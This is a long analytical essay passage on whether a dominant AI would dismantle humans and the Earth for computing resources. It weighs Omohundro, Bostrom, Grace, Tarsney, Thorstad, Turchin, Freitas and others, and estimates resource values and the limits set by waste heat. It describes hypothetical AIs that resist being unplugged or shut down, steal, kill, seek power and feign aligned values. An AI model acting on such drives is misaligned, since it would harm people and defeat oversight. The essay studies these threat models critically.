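Chaisson calls the quantity energy rate density and proposes it as a measure of complexity, "not necessarily of intelligence". He says a machine can have a higher value than a brain without being smarter. He also says a higher value is not always better, because each kind of system works only within a certain range. Too little energy starves the system, and too much destroys it.

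Chaisson also doesn't expect the curve to keep rising steeply. Values for many systems grow slowly, then quickly, and then level off, and he thinks those for engines, aircraft and perhaps society may already be leveling off. The Earth also sets a limit, because all the energy people use ends up as heat. Chaisson calculates that if non-renewable energy use keeps growing by 2 percent a year, waste heat will warm the planet by about 3 °C in about 280 years, even without any greenhouse gases. He concludes that civilization should run on sunlight, which warms the Earth anyway.

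The measure may not work even for complexity. Chaisson infers from the high values of modern aircraft that they must be phenomenally complex, and suggests that this is because they operate in three dimensions. But this assumes that high values indicate complexity, which is what he needs to show, and the hair dryer suggests that they don't. Kelly later wrote that nobody has a measure good enough to settle whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747, although the table he had used gives the 747 a value ten thousand times that of plants.

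Chaisson thinks that new forms of complexity may one day surpass humanity and its tools, but he does not infer that they would absorb humans. When stars formed within galaxies, or animals appeared alongside plants, the new forms coexisted with the old, and he thinks humans and machines might do the same. But he also says that most complex systems in history have gone extinct.

### People and the myth of a superhuman AI

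Kelly does not predict that the Technium will absorb people. In his 2007 talk, he compares it to a child who will grow up and leave home, and he says humanity's job is to give it good values first. He also expects bodies to last. In the 2010 book, he asks what happy being would not want to be embodied, and he bets that cities will still be recognizable in a thousand years. But a list of his theses on the blog *Big Systems* includes the claim that technology "will continue beyond us".

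In the 2007 talk, Kelly also responds to the fear that technology will consume the natural world. He says that the Technium needs many of the things people need, such as clean water, and that technology tends toward recycling and replacing materials with information. His one exception is that the Technium seems insensitive to the loss of species' habitats. This exception is serious for the absorption argument, because an intelligence that took over the ground and the sunlight would be destroying our own habitat.

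Ten years later, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kelly directly addressed the fear that AIs will become so much smarter than people that they take all the resources and humanity goes extinct. He argued that this fear rests on five assumptions for which there was no evidence.

Kelly first disputes the claim that AI was already becoming smarter than people at an exponential rate. He thinks "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. For example, a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do. He also saw exponential growth only in the resources going into AI. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil answered that AI improves level by level, and each new level takes exponentially more computing and more complex algorithms.

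Kelly argues against the idea of a general-purpose mind, saying that human intelligence is itself specialized and that no design can be best at everything. Gildert makes the same point about computronium. Kelly also argues against the idea of human intelligence in silicon. He says that the material affects how well a mind can think in real time, so only something like living tissue will think much like a person. The closer engineers get to making such tissue, the cheaper it becomes to make a human instead, which takes nine months.

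Kelly also sees no reason to believe that intelligence can grow without limit, since no other physical quantity seems to be infinite. Finally, he rejects "thinkism", his term for the belief that a superintelligence would quickly solve most problems. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still have to build a particle collider, and experiments on living cells would still take months or years.

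The argument about specialization has held up worst since 2017, when most AI systems did one job each. A single language model can now write software, translate and work on mathematical proofs. The argument about experiments is still good, but it is a reason to expect delay, and a dominant intelligence could wait.

A larger gap is that an intelligence could be dominant without being superior in every dimension. People cannot match a squirrel's memory for acorns, but they decide whether to cut down the woods. An AI that was worse than humans at many things could still control the resources within its reach if it was good enough at engineering, persuasion and fighting. Limits on intelligence would do little to prevent this unless they were close to the human level. Kelly suggests that they might be, but he gives no evidence.

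Kelly acknowledged that he could be wrong and put the chance of such a takeover at "greater than zero", though very low. He compared it to an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but should not govern other policies, and he supported work on AIs that share human values. He thought the most likely future had hundreds of new kinds of mind, most unlike humans and none good at everything. That would make a single ruler less likely, but competition among many minds could still displace people.

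## The efficiency argument, premise by premise

Kelly's objections are mostly about how intelligent machines can become. But a machine could be intelligent enough to take the Earth apart and have no reason to do it. The efficiency argument is an attempt to supply the reason. It rarely appears in full, but it seems to need five premises:

1. The agent has an aim that more computation always serves.
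2. It can turn the matter and energy that humans use into computing.
3. What it gains by doing so exceeds the cost of the conversion.
4. Nothing else it values outweighs the difference.
5. Nobody can stop it.

All five fit into one inequality. The agent has a reason to convert people and their habitat if

p × (G − L) > K + (1 − p) × R, where G = U(C + ΔC) − U(C).

C is all the computation the agent could do over its future if it left people alone, and ΔC is the extra it would get by converting them. U measures how well a given amount of computation serves the agent's aims, and G is the gain in U from adding ΔC. L is whatever the agent would lose, by its own standards, if the humans were gone, and K is what it would give up to carry out the conversion. The chance that nobody stops the agent is p, and R is what it would lose if somebody did. For a dominant intelligence p is 1, so the condition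 reduces to G > K + L.

K includes the value of whatever else the agent could have done with the same machines and energy. If it can take apart either an asteroid or a city this year, and the asteroid would yield more, it does better to start with the asteroid. This only delays the threat to the city, because an agent whose aim has no limit will eventually run out of asteroids.

Operations per joule and per kilogram affect the inequality only through ΔC and K. If the atoms of a city could do a trillion times more computing in some other arrangement, ΔC would be enormous, but G could still be zero, because G depends on what the agent wants computed and how much of it. Efficiency alone doesn't give an agent an aim, so the argument applies only to an agent that has the right kind of aim and cares little enough about people.

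### Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, printed 2008) that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. He expected advanced AI systems of any design to have "drives", including drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

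Omohundro's usual example is a robot that plays chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, warned that such a robot would try to stop people from unplugging it and would steal resources, because space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives the robot the single goal of winning as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would help, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. When somebody else owns what it needs, it could trade, but theft and murder would also work, and nothing in its goal rules them out.

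The efficiency drive concerns the resources a system already has. Making an improvement in efficiency takes resources once but benefits the system for the rest of its life, so the system should make it early. Omohundro adds the resource balance principle. Suppose the robot divides its power between searching for moves and remembering old games. If one more watt would win it three extra games a year when used for search, but only two when used for memory, it should move power from memory to search until one more watt would win equally many extra games in either use.

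If a dominant intelligence applied this principle to everything within its reach, the result would be close to what the absorption argument predicts. A gram of matter would stay in a human body only if it was at least as useful to the intelligence there as in a processor. But Omohundro measures the benefit in expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results to the intelligence, weighted by their probability, and a gram that computes more does not necessarily add more expected utility.

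To counter the drives, Omohundro recommends building systems with cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws, much as societies restrain human sociopaths. In his robot example, L is zero. Cooperative goals would raise L, and enforcing the laws would lower p.

Yudkowsky's best-known remark on the subject, from a 2008 chapter, is that an AI need not hate or love you to use your atoms for something else, which need not be computing. As in the Riemann case, the AI needs no malice. The remark assumes that L is close to zero, and it doesn't establish how valuable the atoms are or how many resources collecting them would take.

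Bostrom's version is more general. In 2012 he proposed that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that they would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These goals include better thinking, better technology and more resources. He combined this idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

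In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a possible outcome he calls "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal and humanity loses its future as a side effect. The infrastructure could include factories, spacecraft and defenses as well as computers, so his worry does not depend on computronium.

### How much computing is enough

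Whether more computation always serves an aim depends on the aim. Suppose two agents could each gain a net one unit of computing by converting people and their habitat. One is a chess program whose goal is to play as many games as possible against itself. Twice the computing gives it twice the games, so its utility is U(C) = C. The other agent's goal is to be sure that a particular proof contains no mistake. Every ten units of computing halve the chance that an error remains, so its utility is U(C) = 1 − 2^(−C/10), where 1 stands for certainty.

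The table gives the value of one more unit as a percentage of what each agent has already achieved.

| Computing it already has | Chess program | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 10% | 6.7% |
| 100 units | 1% | 0.0065% |
| 1,000 units | 0.1% | 5×10⁻³⁰% |

Each additional unit lets the chess program play the same number of extra games, however many it has already played, but more units soon add almost nothing for the proof checker. Once it had 1,000 units, the proof checker would leave people alone if its goals gave keeping them even 10⁻³¹ times as much weight as the proof.

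But an aim that levels off does not by itself make the agent safe. If the proof checker cares about nothing else, it will convert people anyway, because a minute gain is still a gain. The losses from conversion would not necessarily deter it, because they are mostly lost computing, which now has just as little value to it. The leveling off does limit how much the agent would have to care about people to spare them.

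Many aims fall between these two. A weather forecaster can always use more computing, so the premise that more computation always serves the aim holds in this case. But small errors in a forecast grow exponentially, so each extra day of accuracy takes several times as much computing as the one before, and the gain from adding more may be too small to outweigh any competing consideration.

Some aims can be met completely. An agent that wanted to play a million games and had played them would gain nothing from more hardware. Bostrom replies in *Superintelligence* that such an agent could never be sure it had counted correctly, so it might keep building computers to check. That seems right for an agent with no other concerns, but its gains from more hardware would still shrink toward zero, as the proof checker's do.

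Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* reports a related argument by Daniel Dewey, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An AI that only rewarded itself might still gather energy, space and time to keep anyone from interrupting it. This is a good reason to seek dominance, but it mostly stops applying once the AI is dominant, because nobody can interrupt it then.

The argument also depends on how far into the future the agent's concerns extend. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that an agent might have easily satisfied preferences or care only about the near future. If dismantling a planet takes decades, an agent that cares only about the next month has no reason to start.

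Greater efficiency can even change two agents' incentives in opposite directions. Suppose new hardware does twice as much computing per joule. The chess program could then play twice as many games with each joule it took from people, so it would have more reason to take their energy. An agent that wanted exactly a million games would need half as much energy as before, so it would have less reason to take any from people.

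### Whether an AI would maximize anything

The function U in the inequality belongs to a utility maximizer, an agent that always does whatever best serves one consistent set of preferences. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questions whether AIs will be such agents, but she agrees that most utility maximizers would want to control everything. For example, someone who wants all things to be red and someone who wants all things to be cubes are rivals if either project could fail for lack of energy, even though a universe of red cubes would satisfy both.

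No physical system can be a perfect maximizer, however, because the calculations are too hard. Real systems, which Grace calls pseudo-agents, vary in how close they come. They range from a thermostat to something near the ideal, such as a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by rebuilding the house, buying research and running a mining empire. Grace also imagines a robot between these extremes, which tidies a house by following a huge number of rules like "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It would tidy reliably but never look for strange new ways to make the house tidier, and it would have no reason to turn itself into something that did.

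She also thinks customers might prefer such machines. If a maximizer does great damage whenever somebody describes its goal slightly wrong, people who want useful work done have a reason to buy something less single-minded. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules over staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means.

Omohundro thinks the pressure toward maximizing comes from within the agent. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles, and rivals can exploit such inconsistencies to take its money. An AI that could rewrite itself would therefore want to remove all of them. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way behaves like a utility maximizer.

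Grace replies that removing inconsistencies one at a time may not turn an agent into a maximizer. Imagine an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. If it notices that its opinion of oranges and pears is unstable and decides to like them equally, its preferences still go in a circle. She suspects that most corrections would do better than this one, and she doesn't deny that agents face pressure to become more consistent. But she argues that nobody has measured how strong that pressure is, or how close to a maximizer an AI would have to come before it was dangerous.

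One of her scenarios now looks less plausible. She described a future in which demand was mostly for systems such as GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. Companies have since worked hard on agents that plan and carry out long tasks. These could still be pseudo-agents in her sense. But a system that became dominant by its own efforts would have had to take many opportunities to gain resources, so it would probably not resemble the tidying robot. Her objection therefore works better for a system that people put in charge.

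### Whether most goals lead to power

If an AI does maximize something, its makers may not know what its goal is. Defenders of the argument say this hardly matters, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power. Philosophers have recently tried to work out how far this claim is true.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent whose desires are random and finds that even this agent tends to leave less to chance and to protect the desires it has. This gives Bostrom some support, but *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* points out that Gallow separates two easily confused claims. The first is that power would be useful for a wide range of goals, and the second is that superintelligent agents would actually pursue it.

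In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "a non-trivial grain of truth" in the idea that power is a convergent goal. He defines an agent's power as the range of results it can bring about, including gambles among them, and assumes almost nothing about what the agent wants. If one position offers everything another offers and something more, an agent with random preferences is more likely than not to choose the first. If the larger position also extends the range of possible gambles in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. More money, energy or computing power might do this, so the result gives Omohundro some support.

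Real choices are seldom so clear, because taking one path usually closes off another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power ranks every pair of positions in a way that predicts which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses a choice like this one, with ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out a single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of a single outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. Which position is more powerful depends on what the agent wants. If it likes nine of the ten outcomes, ruling out the tenth guarantees success, while the alternative gives it a chance of 11/12. If it likes only one outcome, ruling out another gives it a chance of 1/9, while the alternative gives it 1/4.

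Converting people is also a trade-off in this sense. The agent gains hardware, but if it cannot bring people back, it loses every future in which they are alive. Its new options therefore do not include all its old ones, and Tarsney's results do not predict that it would convert them. According to Thorstad (2026) in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Gallow makes the similar point that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

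Tarsney thinks his results are more informative about agents with a good chance at near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Most utility maximizers would find such power tempting unless their prospects were already very good or pursuing it required a very large sacrifice. A dominant intelligence already has something close to it. The results help explain why an AI might try to become dominant, but what it would do next depends on its final goals, about which Tarsney assumes nothing.

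He also notes that power isn't always rivalrous. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza, and all are so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Power becomes rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way. The agent in the absorption argument could therefore seek power without taking it from humans if both wanted the same things.

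The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs much more than convergence, which means only that power would help with many goals. The case must also show that agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

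He describes two kinds of agent that would disempower humans completely. One cares far too little about human disempowerment, so L in the inequality is small. The other may care about people reasonably well, but it values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs them, so G is enormous. The two call for different remedies. More concern for people might fix the first agent, but that concern would have to be very strong to restrain an agent like the chess program, whose gains never level off.

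Thorstad's main target is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which is supposed to show that most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open and so to avoid shutdown. In a simplified version, an agent can enter one of ten states and stay there. One state is shutdown, and the other nine are activities. If someone assigns each state a different value at random, shutdown has the highest value only one time in ten.

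Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large set of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave, such as counting different sheep. If Dreamland has 91 states and there are still nine other activities, the same counting implies a 91% chance that the agent will spend its life in Dreamland. Either makers can make most AIs harmless by offering them Dreamland, or counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will want. Thorstad favors the second conclusion. There are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the street than to help her, but a decent person is still unlikely to harm her. Agents acquire their values through learning, which doesn't produce them at random.

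This is a good objection to the counting argument, but it depends on how well training works. Thorstad is optimistic about that. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that a language model can recognize an unacceptable plan when somebody describes it, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do during a long task if a harmful shortcut were available and nobody had asked about it.

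Grace is hopeful for a related reason. People once worried that someone writing down human values for an AI would leave out something essential, such as a dislike of boredom. She compares this omission to a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face. Systems that learn from many examples of faces hardly ever leave it out. But she allows that training might accidentally produce an AI that only pretended to have learned the right values, and its real values could then be almost anything.

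Other philosophers doubt the argument at different points:

- Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, partly because it may care a little about the people who live in them. The comparison is somewhat generous to AI, since people run states and tend to care about people already.
- Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. More computing might promote a goal compared with doing nothing, for example, but not compared with the best alternative use of the same resources.
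- Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to pursue any goal it has.

If Southan and colleagues are right, an agent could begin a centuries-long conversion and rationally lose interest halfway through. One reply, quoted in a LessWrong post about the paper, is that AIs may well judge the whole future by their current values. Such an agent would see a later change in its values as a loss and try to prevent it. The reply seems right for such agents, and the chess robot is presumably one, since it wants games to continue after today.

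None of these objections shows that a dominant AI would leave people alone. Tarsney points out that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should be more than enough to worry anyone. But he also says he hasn't shown that real AIs will have anything like random goals, and the theorems yield such a percentage only under that assumption.

### Competition without a ruler

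Tarsney expects convergence to predict much less in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and no agent can hope to gain all of it. But competition in such a world is a separate danger, because it can reward efficiency whether or not anybody values it.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) imagines the solar system after 2100. People on Earth live comfortably on taxes paid by robot companies, which have laws built into their minds. The Exes live farther out and are free of those laws. Some are abandoned divisions of robot companies, and others are former humans who gave up their legal rights and their place on Earth to become machines. An Ex that falls behind its neighbors "is likely to be eaten", and the winner reuses the loser's matter, energy and useful thoughts. Moravec thinks this may routinely happen to humans who wait too long to leave Earth, and compares them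 to newly hatched turtles scrambling to the sea under hungry birds.

But he does not expect constant war. Superintelligences should have the foresight to settle most conflicts through compromises, joint ventures or mergers, and some humans might negotiate good terms before a larger mind absorbed them. Exes would also live long and remember billions of acquaintances, so a reputation for decency would be valuable. His laws for robot companies could extend to defending the Earth.

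Bostrom fears that this kind of competition could also produce a rich society in which nobody is conscious. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he considers a remedy he calls a singleton, a single authority at the highest level that could prevent the competition. So dominance makes absorption possible in one version of the argument but might prevent it in the other.

In "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998), Hanson applies similar reasoning to settlers spreading between the stars. The settlers at the frontier will be those who got there first, whatever most settlers want, so selection favors habits that speed colonization. Hanson's model can leave large quiet regions full of unused resources. A race can therefore reward speed over thoroughness, and the winners need not turn everything they pass into efficient computers.

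Competition changes all of the five premises except the one that human matter and energy can be turned into computing. No agent needs an insatiable aim, because agents that expand will come to outnumber those that are content with what they have. Conversion now has to give an agent a competitive advantage soon enough to matter. An agent may care a great deal about people and still be unable to spare them without falling behind its competitors. No single agent has to be unstoppable, as long as people can't defend themselves and the competitors can't agree to protect them.

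How far protecting people would set a group of machines back depends on how long it has to compete. Suppose that one group grows by 10 percent a year, and that another grows by 9 percent because it spends the difference on protecting people. If each began with a millionth of the available matter, they would run out within about 145 years, when the faster group would be less than four times as large as the other. The gap would reach about 9,000 times after 1,000 years, but growth at these rates can't last that long. Whether a fourfold advantage would let the faster group absorb the slower one depends on how difficult attack and defense are. If defense takes far fewer resources than attack, the slower group could survive and keep protecting people indefinitely.

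## What human bodies and the Earth are worth as raw material

Machines that grew by 9 percent a year instead of 10 in order to protect people would be giving up a lot. They might need to give up far less, since human bodies are a tiny part of the Solar System. Nearly all the resources they would forgo are what people need around them, so the amount depends on whether people live in computers, in space stations or on an intact Earth.

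### Turchin's estimate

Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risks, estimated in an online essay how much an AI would gain by using everybody's atoms. He assumed 7.5 billion people at 70 kilograms each, or 5.25×10¹¹ kilograms in total. The planets together weigh about 2.6×10²⁷ kilograms, most of it in Jupiter, so using human bodies as well would add only about 2×10⁻¹⁶ to the available material, or two parts in ten quadrillion. His summary line gives a figure ten times smaller, presumably by mistake.

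Turchin assumes that the AI has nanotechnology that can take planets apart but has not yet left the Solar System. Human atoms would hardly matter once it reached other stars. He also assumes that the AI values only atoms, not energy or information, and that their value is linear, so each kilogram is worth as much as the one before.

The last two assumptions matter most. Under them, a kilogram of hydrogen deep inside Jupiter is worth as much as a kilogram of carbon on the Earth's surface, and a kilogram in the first week is worth as much as a kilogram thirty years later. Turchin himself says the argument may fail for a young AI, because the Earth's surface would be its most convenient source of material.

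His earlier paper *Message to Any Future AI* also gives the low value of human atoms as one of several reasons for an AI to leave people alive. People might be useful in some other way, and almost any other use would outweigh a gain of 2×10⁻¹⁶.

### Three ways to keep people alive

An AI that spared people's bodies but took away their air and food would still kill them. Turchin therefore considers three ways to keep them alive. The AI could leave the Earth whole. If it took the Earth apart, it could upload people into computers, which he supposes might weigh a thousandth as much as their bodies. Or it could build space habitats where they would live much as they do now, using a thousand kilograms of structure for each kilogram of person.

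| Way of keeping people | Mass set aside | Share of planetary mass | Share of the Sun's light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading | 5.25×10⁸ kg | 2×10⁻¹⁹ | depends on the upload |
| Space habitats | 5.25×10¹⁴ kg | 2×10⁻¹³ | about 3×10⁻¹³ |
| Leaving the Earth whole | 6×10²⁴ kg | 2×10⁻³ | 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ |

Turchin's thousandfold allowance comes to 70 tonnes per person, which may be too little. A 1975 NASA study designed a rotating habitat for 10,000 people that weighed about 10 million tonnes, nearly all of it radiation shielding. At 1,000 tonnes per person, housing everybody would take 3×10⁻¹² of the planets' mass, which is about fifteen times Turchin's share but still tiny. These habitats would hold only people and what they eat, and nearly all other living things would be lost.

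Most of the habitats' light is for growing food. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) puts the heat output of all human bodies at about 10¹² watts. If crops store about 1 percent of the light that falls on them, feeding everyone takes about 10¹⁴ watts of light.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky writes that the Earth catches 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. An AI that enclosed the Sun could therefore keep the Earth lit by giving up that fraction of the Sun's energy. He doubts that it would give up even this much.

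Leaving the Earth whole ties up ten billion times as much mass as building habitats would, but less than two thousand times as much light. The ratio for mass is so much larger because almost all of the Earth's material lies far below anything people use and helps them mainly by holding down the air.

### What is scarce

The Earth's share of the Solar System varies even more once the kinds of material are distinguished.

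| Scarce resource | The Earth's share |
|---|---|
| Mass of the four rocky planets | 50% |
| Elements heavier than helium outside the Sun | about 4% |
| Mass of all the planets | 0.2% |
| Mass of the whole Solar System, including the Sun | 3×10⁻⁶ |
| Sunlight | 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ |

If an AI wanted rock and metal but couldn't mine the depths of Jupiter, the Earth would hold half of its supply. The 4 percent figure uses Kurzweil's count of the heavier elements, most of which lie inside the giant planets. Nobody knows how to build a machine that turns any kind of matter completely into energy, but an AI that had one would care only about total mass. The Earth would then yield about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 45 million years, and the Sun would yield 330,000 times more.

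A computer that erases a bit at every step runs out of energy long before it runs out of material, so the relevant figure for the Earth is in the bottom row. Reversible computers and large memories can use much more material, so the rows above matter for them too.

Even the figure in the bottom row is a minimum. A gap in a shell around the Sun would have to be much wider than the Earth, because the Sun is a disk in the sky. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the light on its way to the Earth fills a circle about 430,000 kilometers in radius, which covers 1.4×10⁻⁵ of the shell's area. The gap would also have to follow the Earth around its orbit. Nearly all the light that came through would miss the Earth, and a second layer of collectors farther out could catch it. The loss would fall to 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output only if the AI built that second layer or lit the Earth with lamps on the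 shell.

### Land, sunlight and ore

If an AI placed no value on people, they would probably die because it had taken something they depended on, before machines came for their bodies in the way Yudkowsky's remark about atoms leads people to picture. The planet weighs ten trillion times as much as the people on it. Its fields, rivers and mines are also easier to take than people, because people can flee.

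An AI would need little material to block all the sunlight reaching Earth. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) considers self-replicating machines small enough to float in the air, which would run on sunlight and build copies from the carbon in carbon dioxide. At a radius of 275 nanometers, enough of them to shade the whole Earth would weigh 3.7×10¹¹ kilograms, less than humanity weighs. Freitas calculates that if nothing slowed their spread, a single machine could multiply to that number in two days.

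Such machines are hypothetical, and Freitas also describes nets of defensive robots that could clear them from the sky within days. The arithmetic still shows that the mass an AI uses is a poor measure of the harm it does, since a layer of dust would have the same effect on a wheat field as a layer of solar panels.

A closed shell around the Sun at Mercury's distance would capture the sunlight that now reaches the Earth. The Earth would be dark but not frozen, because the shell would have to release the Sun's power as heat unless the AI stored it or beamed it elsewhere. The Earth would receive about as much power in this infrared radiation as it now receives in sunlight, but plants cannot live on infrared.

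An AI could also use the Earth's ore. Turchin mentions that water and life have sorted the Earth's elements into rich deposits, which is a reason to mine here rather than on planets where the elements are mixed together. But the Earth's gravity makes its material hard to lift, so an AI that meant to build in space might send up a small amount of advanced machinery and mine the rest from asteroids. Turchin also thinks the Pacific and its floor might supply a young AI with enough material without much damage to the biosphere.

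Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to the argument that an AI would spare humans because other resources are abundant. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says that an indifferent AI could harvest energy from both the Sun and the biosphere. It would therefore consider whether the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect, not whether the Sun contains more.

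That is the right test for an AI with machines to spare, and living things probably pass it. Freitas estimates that burning the whole biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in a week. At his figure of 10⁷ joules per kilogram, human bodies would supply as much energy as 30 seconds of that sunlight. An AI short of machines would start with richer sources, but that would only delay the harm, as with the asteroid and the city.

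### Waste heat

An AI's machines would add to the waste heat that Chaisson warns about, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko raised the problem in 1969. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) quotes his calculation that, if the heat humans produce kept growing at the rate of the time, it would rival the energy coming from the Sun in less than two hundred years. That implies growth of about 5 percent a year.

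People have time to react to growth like that, but they might not if the machines built more machines. Suppose the machines' energy use started at the 18 trillion watts that people now use and doubled every year. Chaisson's warming of 3 °C, which takes about 280 years at 2 percent growth, would take eight years. After about thirteen years, the machines would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs in sunlight. If surface temperature rises with the fourth root of the total heat, the average would then be near 70 °C and would reach the boiling point of water within another year. Real warming would be greater, because hot oceans put more water vapor into the air and the vapor traps heat.

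In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could die as a side effect of an AI's expansion. An AI could keep building power stations and computers until its growth was limited by how fast the Earth could shed heat rather than by fuel. If it didn't care about living things, it would let the planet warm to the highest temperature its hardware could tolerate, which could be much hotter than people can survive.

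The claim about fuel is consistent with physics. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release about 1.6×10³¹ joules. The machines in the example would give off about 2.2×10¹⁷ watts when water boiled, and at that rate the deuterium would last for more than two million years. However, nobody has a working fusion power station. The argument needs a source of that kind because machines that ran on sunlight already falling on the Earth would add little heat, although they would take up light and land.

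Computers that fill a planet can erase more bits per second if they run hot, because the planet has a fixed surface from which to radiate heat. If its absolute temperature doubles, the surface sheds sixteen times as much heat while each erasure takes only twice the energy, so the machines can erase eight times as many bits per second. An owner should keep the computers cold if energy is the limit, since each erasure then takes less of it. On an Earth crowded with computers, where radiating surface is the limit, letting them heat up would kill everybody.

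Still, the Earth would be a poor place for a large computer. At 1,000 K, its surface could radiate about 3×10¹⁹ watts, less than a ten-millionth of the Sun's output. A system that used more power would need most of its hardware in space, where it could keep adding radiators. Heat therefore threatens people most while the machines are numerous enough to warm the planet but have not yet moved elsewhere. That period might last only a few years but would do permanent damage.

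An AI that moved into space could still endanger the Earth. A sphere around the Sun that radiated all the Sun's output at 300 K would have a radius 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, so the Earth would be inside it. If the inner face radiated as freely as the outer one, the Earth would have to radiate at 333 K to stay in balance, compared with 255 K now. (Greenhouse gases keep the ground warmer than the temperature at which the Earth radiates.) An AI could prevent this heating by choosing materials that radiate little inward, if it had a reason to.

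### When the Earth's surface is the nearest material

Turchin's share of 2×10⁻¹⁶ treats all the planets as if they were within reach from the start, but a young system would have only what was near the laboratory. Living things might be attractive to such a system because, according to Freitas, molecular machines would treat biomass as a valuable ore for both carbon and energy. Carbon makes up about 23 percent of biomass but 0.03 percent of the Earth's crust. Plants and animals also contain energy, whereas ordinary rock has almost none. By his figures, the natural radioactivity in rock supplies at most a few ten-millionths of a watt per cubic meter, and molecular machines need at least 100,000 watts per cubic meter.

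Each square meter of land carries about 10 kilograms of biomass, which holds some 10⁸ joules of usable energy. Eight hours of strong sunshine on the same area provide at most a tenth of that, so a system that needed energy quickly could get at least ten days' worth of solar energy from the biomass at once.

Human bodies would still be a minor source of raw material, since they contain only about 10⁻⁴ of the carbon in living things. Coal contains both carbon and energy, and Freitas's inventory lists at least nine times as much carbon in coal as in the biosphere. Forests are easier to reach because they are on the surface, but a system able to dig might prefer coal. Living tissue is also short of some elements that Freitas's machines would need. The existing designs are 4 to 8 percent sulfur, while a human body is 0.2 percent. Waiting for sulfur could slow the machines' reproduction by a factor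 of up to 41.

Freitas calls the destruction of the biosphere by such machines "global ecophagy". His estimate starts with one machine of 70 million atoms that takes 100 seconds to build its own mass. If nothing interfered, its copies could convert all the carbon in the biosphere in a little over two hours.

Heat makes this impossible for the kind of machine Freitas considered likely. Building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 megajoules. If the Earth is to warm by no more than 4 °C, the last doubling of the machine population has to take about 20 months. If the average temperature is allowed to reach 27 °C, the doubling takes about four months, and if it is allowed to reach the boiling point of water, about twelve days. Machines that released a thousandth as much heat could finish the last doubling in about 17 minutes at the boiling point, but Freitas knew of no design for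 them.

He presents the 20 months as the time for the whole process. But by his own rule, the period when heat limits the pace lasts about twice as long as the final doubling, so the total would be more than three years.

Peter McCluskey pointed out a gap in the argument. The machines could cut living things into pieces small enough to disable them and leave most of the chemical work for later, which would produce much less heat. The heat limit therefore restricts how fast the machines could convert living things, but death could come much sooner.

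Machines that did not need carbon could do similar harm. Freitas imagines solar-powered machines, made from the silicon, aluminum and iron in rock, that would spread over the land like lichens. In about 2.6 years they would match the mass of the biosphere and would have converted the top centimeter of all the continents.

Freitas found the heat reassuring because slow machines give people time to respond and fast ones are easy to detect. He also thought that machines able to consume the biosphere were very unlikely to arise by accident because they would be so hard to build. Neither point helps against a dominant intelligence, which could build them on purpose. Detecting the machines would not help if nobody could stop the intelligence that built them.

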